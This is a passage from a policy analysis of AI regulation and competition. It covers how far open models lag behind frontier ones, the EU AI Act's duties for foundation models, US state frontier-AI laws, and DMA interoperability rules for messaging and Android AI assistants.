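The gap hasn't narrowed steadily. Raschka finds that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, compared with three months in its earlier estimate.

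The estimated lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. It finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, but by Raschka's measure that model was further behind than several later ones. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have stronger unreleased models. Three months is therefore a fair estimate for released models on one broad index, and the gap may be longer for some abilities.

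The developer of an open model can still reduce the risk before releasing it, and Brown's rule should take account of this. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. One safeguard may therefore achieve little when a model's general ability is rising quickly.

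### EU law on foundation models

Brown thought the secrecy around GPT-4 and Bard "should alarm regulators", and wanted the law to require transparency. The EU's AI Act now requires much of this transparency. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document certain information for regulators and for companies that build on their models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control.

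The recruitment firm would therefore have a right to some of the information Brown wanted it to have. The employer and the applicant would get less, because the Act doesn't require developers to publish the full documentation.

Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Meta declined to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. Developers that don't sign must comply another way.

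Companies that modify a model rarely take on the same duties. A company becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, its duties cover only the modification, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. The recruitment firm's fine-tuning would almost certainly fall below the threshold. That spares a small firm a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of harm, because fine-tuning on a small set of biased hiring records can do a lot of damage.

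Brown quoted Mozilla's argument that the law should exempt open-source models if their developers gave downstream users the information they needed to comply. The EU has since adopted a narrower exemption. It can cover models under free and open-source licences, but PPC Land notes that it excludes those with systemic risk and those whose developers charge for commercial use. The duties therefore still apply to the most capable open models.

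### Enforcement and delay

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions. Developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the think tank FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

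The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But the Office's model evaluation unit had just 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

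The Act partly solves the problem of too many regulators. The Commission alone enforces the rules on models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on particular systems (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office about its developer. This gives the recruitment firm a way to raise problems further up the supply chain, as Brown had wanted, even if it is too small to negotiate with the developer directly.

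The rules for the recruitment tool itself have been delayed. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use, and the duties for such uses were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The EU left the duties on foundation models in place. For now this is almost the reverse of what Google wanted, because the model's developer already has its new duties, while the high-risk duties for the recruitment tool do not yet apply.

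### State laws in the United States

Three American states have passed laws aimed at the largest developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

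Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. These audits could address the complaint that regulators have to rely on developers' own declarations.

These state laws would help the recruitment firm less than the EU's would. A published safety framework may describe how a developer prepares for a catastrophe without giving a customer the test results it needs to find bias in a hiring tool.

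## Interoperability as a competition rule, and whether it suits AI markets

The recruitment firm may get better documents from its model's developer under the EU's rules, but it will have little bargaining power unless it can switch to another developer. In his work on competition, Brown asks how customers can keep that option when one company dominates a market. His main answer is interoperability, which he worked out for social networks and messaging apps before chatbots became popular.

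### The 2020 report

In *Interoperability as a tool for competition regulation*, Brown (2020) argues that the law should require the largest online platforms to connect with their competitors. The Open Society Foundations, a philanthropic network, funded the research. Brown interviewed developers, officials and campaigners, but relied mostly on recent reviews of digital competition, especially a year-long study by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which had legal powers to demand information from companies.

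Brown argues that a platform can serve another million users cheaply because it spends most of its money on things like software development. Network effects also make it hard for competitors to win over its users. Brown quotes the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, who wrote that convincing ten connected people to switch is more than ten times as hard as convincing one. Mastodon's developer, Eugen Rochko, said people would even join a social network "based on smoke signals" if everyone they knew was there.

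A dominant firm therefore gains by refusing to connect. The CMA found that Facebook had protected itself from competition by controlling, and sometimes degrading, the access it gave to other platforms. Until December 2018, Facebook banned competitors from using its APIs to copy its core functions.

Competition authorities can order a company to interoperate with competitors after an investigation, but some cases have taken seven years. Brown cites the economist Jean Tirole's point that a fine does little for a competitor that has already gone out of business. A review for the UK Treasury added that authorities can't revise their orders as technology changes. Brown concludes that the duty to interoperate should apply in advance.

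According to the CMA, Google earned more than 90% of the £7.3 billion spent on search advertising in the UK in 2019, and Facebook probably earned more than half of the £5.5 billion spent on display advertising. These figures support Brown's concern about dominance better than they support interoperability as a remedy. People can change search engines without persuading their friends to do the same, so Google's share of search can't be due to the kind of network effect that kept people on Facebook.

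Brown also reports the main economic objection, made by Wolfgang Kerber and Heike Schweitzer, that the law has less reason to interfere if people commonly use several platforms, because they can already reach everyone. The CMA found that people who used other social networks nearly always used Facebook as well, which partly counters this argument. BEREC (2023), the body of European telecoms regulators, later found a similar pattern in messaging, where many people used more than one app but a few companies still had most of the market.

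### An invented example

Suppose a town has two messaging networks, one with 90 users and one with 10, and nobody uses both. The table shows how many other people each person can reach.

| Person | Before connection | After connection |
|---|---|---|
| User of the large network | 89 | 99 |
| User of the small network | 9 | 99 |
| Newcomer who joins the large network | 90 | 100 |
| Newcomer who joins the small network | 10 | 100 |

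Users of both networks gain from the connection, but the large network loses its advantage. Newcomers no longer need a very good reason to choose the small network, and can join whichever has better privacy or fewer advertisements. The large network's owner may therefore refuse a connection that its own users would like.

The numbers are based on the assumption that all contacts are equally valuable, which they aren't. If a newcomer only wants to talk to five friends and they all use the small network, she has no lock-in problem.

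The CMA thought the duty should at first bind only Facebook. In the example, the large network would have to accept messages from the small one if asked, but the small one could decline to connect. A duty on both could burden a new company with the cost of supporting its competitor's features. The CMA expected the right balance to change over time, so a regulator would need to review it.

### Kinds of interoperability

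Vertical interoperability connects products that people use together, as when someone edits a Word document on an iPad and stores it in Dropbox. Horizontal interoperability connects competing products, and would let a Telegram user join a family's WhatsApp group. Companies are usually more willing to offer vertical interoperability because it makes their own product more useful. They are less willing when they also sell a rival to the product being connected, as Apple does with payments on the iPhone.

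Brown also uses three types of interoperability from a 2019 report by advisers to Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner. Protocol interoperability lets two products connect, as when another company's server software works with Windows. Full protocol interoperability lets direct competitors, such as two messaging services, work together. Data interoperability gives one service continuous access, with the user's permission, to their data on another.

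The advisers warned that full protocol interoperability could make services too similar and give competitors opportunities to collude. Brown would therefore limit standards to the core features of mature services. The CMA similarly thought that standardising text, pictures and videos on social media would not hold back much innovation, because these features were already old.

In his technical companion paper, Brown turns these distinctions into a scale. At level 0, users can connect an outside service to a platform only if the platform agrees, while at level 1 they don't need its agreement. Levels 2 and 3 add public and then private interaction with the platform's users, including messages and contact lists. At level 4, people can replace parts of the platform with competing products or interact seamlessly with its users from another service. The higher levels give users more freedom but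 may need more regulation and more complex technology.

One of his interviewees, an engineer at a small company, preferred shared protocols to APIs because a company usually designs its API alone, while a protocol needs agreement from both sides. Another interviewee, in the 2020 report, worried that dominant companies might follow the rules but deliberately write bad standards. A regulator would therefore have to check that a connection works well in practice.

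### Messaging under the Digital Markets Act

The EU adopted part of this programme in the Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022. The Act regulates "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. The European Parliament had wanted gatekeepers to make both their messaging services and their social networks interoperable, but the final text requires this only for messaging. Brown and Marsden's 2013 case about Facebook therefore succeeded only in part.

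In his 2022 OpenForum Europe paper, *Private Messaging Interoperability In The EU Digital Markets Act*, Brown expected users of apps such as Element to be able to send encrypted messages to people on much larger services by mid-2024. Element builds on Matrix, an open standard for messaging between separate services.

It took longer than that. Meta published terms, including security conditions, for other apps to connect to WhatsApp. Tech Policy Press' *A playbook for end-to-end encrypted messaging interoperability* discusses these terms. In November 2025, Meta announced that European WhatsApp users would be able to message users of two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. Apple's iMessage, which Brown had expected the Act to cover, is not subject to the duty because the European Commission decided in 2024 not to designate it.

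WhatsApp users have to turn the feature on, which could greatly reduce its effect. In the invented example, if only 18 of the large network's 90 users turned it on, someone on the small network could reach 27 people instead of 99, and would probably keep both apps.

### The security objection

Blessing and Anderson (2023) argue in *One Protocol to Rule Them All?* that connecting end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, creates many security and privacy problems. In a summary in Schneier on Security's *The Security Vulnerabilities of Message Interoperability* (2023), they ask how the networks will manage encryption keys, confirm users' identities and moderate content. They also ask how much metadata, such as the time of a message, the companies will have to share.

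For example, a WhatsApp user might get a message from someone on another app who says he is her brother. WhatsApp would have to trust the other company to check his identity and supply the right key. If that company made a mistake, a stranger could read the conversation even though the encryption worked.

Brown had addressed some of these concerns a year earlier in *Key points on DMA interoperability and encryption* (2022), a post on his website that Alec Muffett's blog republished. He wrote that he had supported end-to-end encryption since he was an undergraduate and wouldn't advocate a policy he thought would damage it. The duty applies only if the connection preserves "the level of security, including end-to-end encryption where applicable". Gatekeepers can also take necessary and proportionate steps to protect their services. Smaller services such as Signal don't have to connect.

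The timetable also allows for the difficulty. Gatekeepers start with messages and files sent between two people, add group chats after two years and calls after four, and can ask the Commission for more time.

This is a good answer to the fear that the law would force WhatsApp to weaken its encryption. It is less helpful on identity and keys, because a legal duty to preserve security doesn't specify how engineers should do it. The EFF, an American digital rights group, supports interoperability but thought these questions would take years to resolve, much longer than the Act allowed. Meta's delay is consistent with that view, though Meta would also have a reason to delay if it didn't want competitors on its network.

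Writers also disagree about whether the benefits justify the effort. The Internet Governance Project's *The EC Digital Markets Act's Misguided Moves* (2022) accuses the EU of repeating telecoms regulators' mistakes by requiring interconnection without knowing what it will cost or how much competition it will bring. Brown's 2020 report quotes a much more favourable account of European telecoms, in which Martin Cave, Christos Genakos and Tommaso Valletti credit regulation with falling prices and wider use. But they assessed 25 years of reforms that also ended state monopolies, so their findings don't show how much interconnection achieved on its own.

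### Whether chatbots have the same problem

In his 2023 paper on AI supply chains, Brown predicted that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would do well in foundation models. He asked for ex ante powers for the Digital Markets Unit, the part of the CMA that deals with large technology companies. He did not propose an interoperability duty for AI in that paper, and he doesn't appear to have proposed one since. He was still working on the subject in mid-2025, when the competition law blog Competition Wave (2025) announced that he would speak about lessons from Europe's experience.

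His prediction was partly right. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of foundation models. Amazon and Microsoft have a large interest in the success of Anthropic and OpenAI, as investors and suppliers of cloud computing.

The case for horizontal interoperability is much weaker for chatbots than for messaging. A user of a small chatbot could get equally good answers however many of her neighbours used a larger one, and she could switch without asking anyone to join her. More users may still help a chatbot indirectly, by giving its maker more data and attracting developers who connect their products to it.

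A chatbot may also hold years of a person's conversations and preferences, which would make her reluctant to switch to another. Data interoperability could make switching easier. Even simple data portability, which does little for someone whose friends stay on Facebook, could let a chatbot user take most of what she needs.

AI markets resemble Brown's vertical cases more closely. A chatbot on a phone may need access to the microphone, the screen and other apps, and the maker of the operating system controls all of these. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025), published by George Washington University's competition laboratory, finds that lock-in and tipping, where one company takes most of a market, are most likely in services close to the user, and identifies phones as a particular concern.

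The 2020 report includes an early example from the BBC's director of radio, who told a parliamentary hearing that a few American companies were gaining too much power over smart speakers and suggested that people should be able to choose their voice assistant. Six years later, the European Commission required something similar on Android phones.

### The Android decision

About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. Google's assistant, Gemini, can use many Android functions that other assistants can't. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from Bruegel, describes this as a bottleneck for AI on phones. Article 6(7) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to open operating system features to other companies, and the paper argues that the EU can use this rule to keep one firm from taking over the market.

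The Commission used that article on 16 July 2026 in a decision covering 11 Android features, according to its *Alphabet specification proceedings* page. People will be able to start another company's assistant with a spoken phrase or by holding down the home button. With their permission, the assistant will be able to read what is on the screen, send messages through other apps and order groceries in the background. It will also be able to run its own models on the phone under the same conditions as Google's.

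Google must provide this access free of charge and give competitors any new functions of these features as soon as its own services get them. Most of the changes are due by 1 August 2027, but Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own phrases at once.

Although this looks like vertical interoperability, it comes near the top of Brown's scale because the other assistants compete directly with Gemini. Google would be helping its competitors, so it has less reason to cooperate than a phone maker without its own assistant.

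The decision also lets Google require other assistants to meet privacy and security standards for five sensitive features, including screen automation, although independent bodies will be able to certify assistants too. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the gate*, a legal analysis, finds that the final version gives Google back some of the control an April draft had taken away. If Google set the standards too high, it could keep competitors out while appearing to protect users. The Commission has tried to limit this risk by banning other commercial conditions and requiring a decision on each application within four weeks.

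A second decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines from January 2027, at a price set by a formula. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), chatbots that offer search can receive the data too. Access to the data may help a new search service more than interoperability between search engines would, because it would address Google's advantage in data.

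Google has appealed both decisions to the EU's General Court. It argues that they would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. It also says Android is already open to other services, as Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports.

The security concern deserves attention even though it serves Google's interests. An assistant that can read the screen and act in other apps could do far more damage than a messaging app that delivers a forged message. But Gemini already has this access, so the question is whether another assistant could meet the same standards. Competition authorities promised in a 2024 statement, quoted in the Benton Institute's *Joint Statement on Competition in Generative AI Foundation Models and AI Products*, to scrutinize closely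 any claims that interoperability requires sacrifices in privacy and security.

These decisions are much closer to Brown and Marsden's preferred remedy than fines are, since they specify what Google's software has to allow. But a week later the Commission also fined Google €890 million in two other DMA cases, including €460 million for favouring its own services in search results (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Brown and Marsden had discussed the same complaint about search results in 2013.

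### Whether AI agents make the rules unnecessary

An AI agent that can operate any app might connect services without the help of the companies that run them. It could read a message in one app, copy it into another and send back the reply. Brown's technical paper gives a precedent from the 2000s, when the startup Mint wrote software that collected customers' data from their banks' websites without the banks' cooperation. Open banking schemes later gave customers a more formal way to share this data.

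This would save people some effort, but it wouldn't free them from a dominant network. An agent can read someone's WhatsApp messages only through her WhatsApp account, so she remains a customer. In the invented example, she would still have to join the large network before her agent could reach the 90 users there.

The agent also needs permission to operate the apps. On Android, the main tool for this is Computer Control, which Google has reserved for its own services. The Commission's decision would open it to others. Agents may therefore reduce the need for horizontal rules between apps but increase the need for vertical rules on phones.

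### Models, cloud computing and the scope of the law

The recruitment firm has a different problem, because it buys access to a model through an API and may compete with the model's owner. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to bar model providers from unjustly discriminating against such customers in price, speed or quality. Their rule is closer to net neutrality, one of the five cases in *Regulating Code*, than to a duty to connect. Brown and Marsden returned to that comparison in a 2023 article on app stores and the debate that led to the DMA.

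Such a rule would stop a developer from giving the firm a slower model than its own recruitment product uses. It wouldn't make changing suppliers easier, because the firm would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing on the new model. The firm could instead use an open model, but it would then have to run the model itself or pay someone else to.

The firm's choice may also be narrower than it looks if several models run on the same company's computers. The DMA High-Level Group (2025), which brings together European digital regulators, notes that AI services depend heavily on cloud computing, which a few companies dominate. Interoperability would let customers move their data and software between clouds more easily, but it wouldn't give a new company the money to build data centres.

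In its first review of the DMA, published on 28 April 2026, the Commission concluded that it was too early to amend the Act but that cloud services might need specific changes, according to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*. Slaughter and May's *Cloud and AI in focus for DMA* explains that the Commission might still regulate AI services as virtual assistants or create a new category for them.

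The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) opposes listing AI as a separate category. It argues that AI is a collection of different technologies and uses, so a single label would confuse enforcement and could hold back innovation. This is a good objection to a general interoperability duty for AI, which would treat a phone assistant and a medical imaging tool alike. It doesn't apply to the Android decision, where the Commission regulates an operating system it had already designated and specifies the features Google must open.

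The UK has since given the CMA the kind of powers Brown wanted. Under a 2024 law, the CMA can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then set rules for it. In October 2025 it designated Google in search, and both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. It left the Gemini assistant out of the search designation but said it would keep that under review.

The CMA has not used these powers on cloud computing. According to Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act*, the threat of designation led Amazon and Microsoft to improve interoperability and lower egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud. The CMA planned to start investigating Microsoft's business software in May 2026. The cloud concessions came without a long dispute over technical rules, but Amazon and Microsoft may have less reason to keep them if they stop expecting the CMA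 to act.
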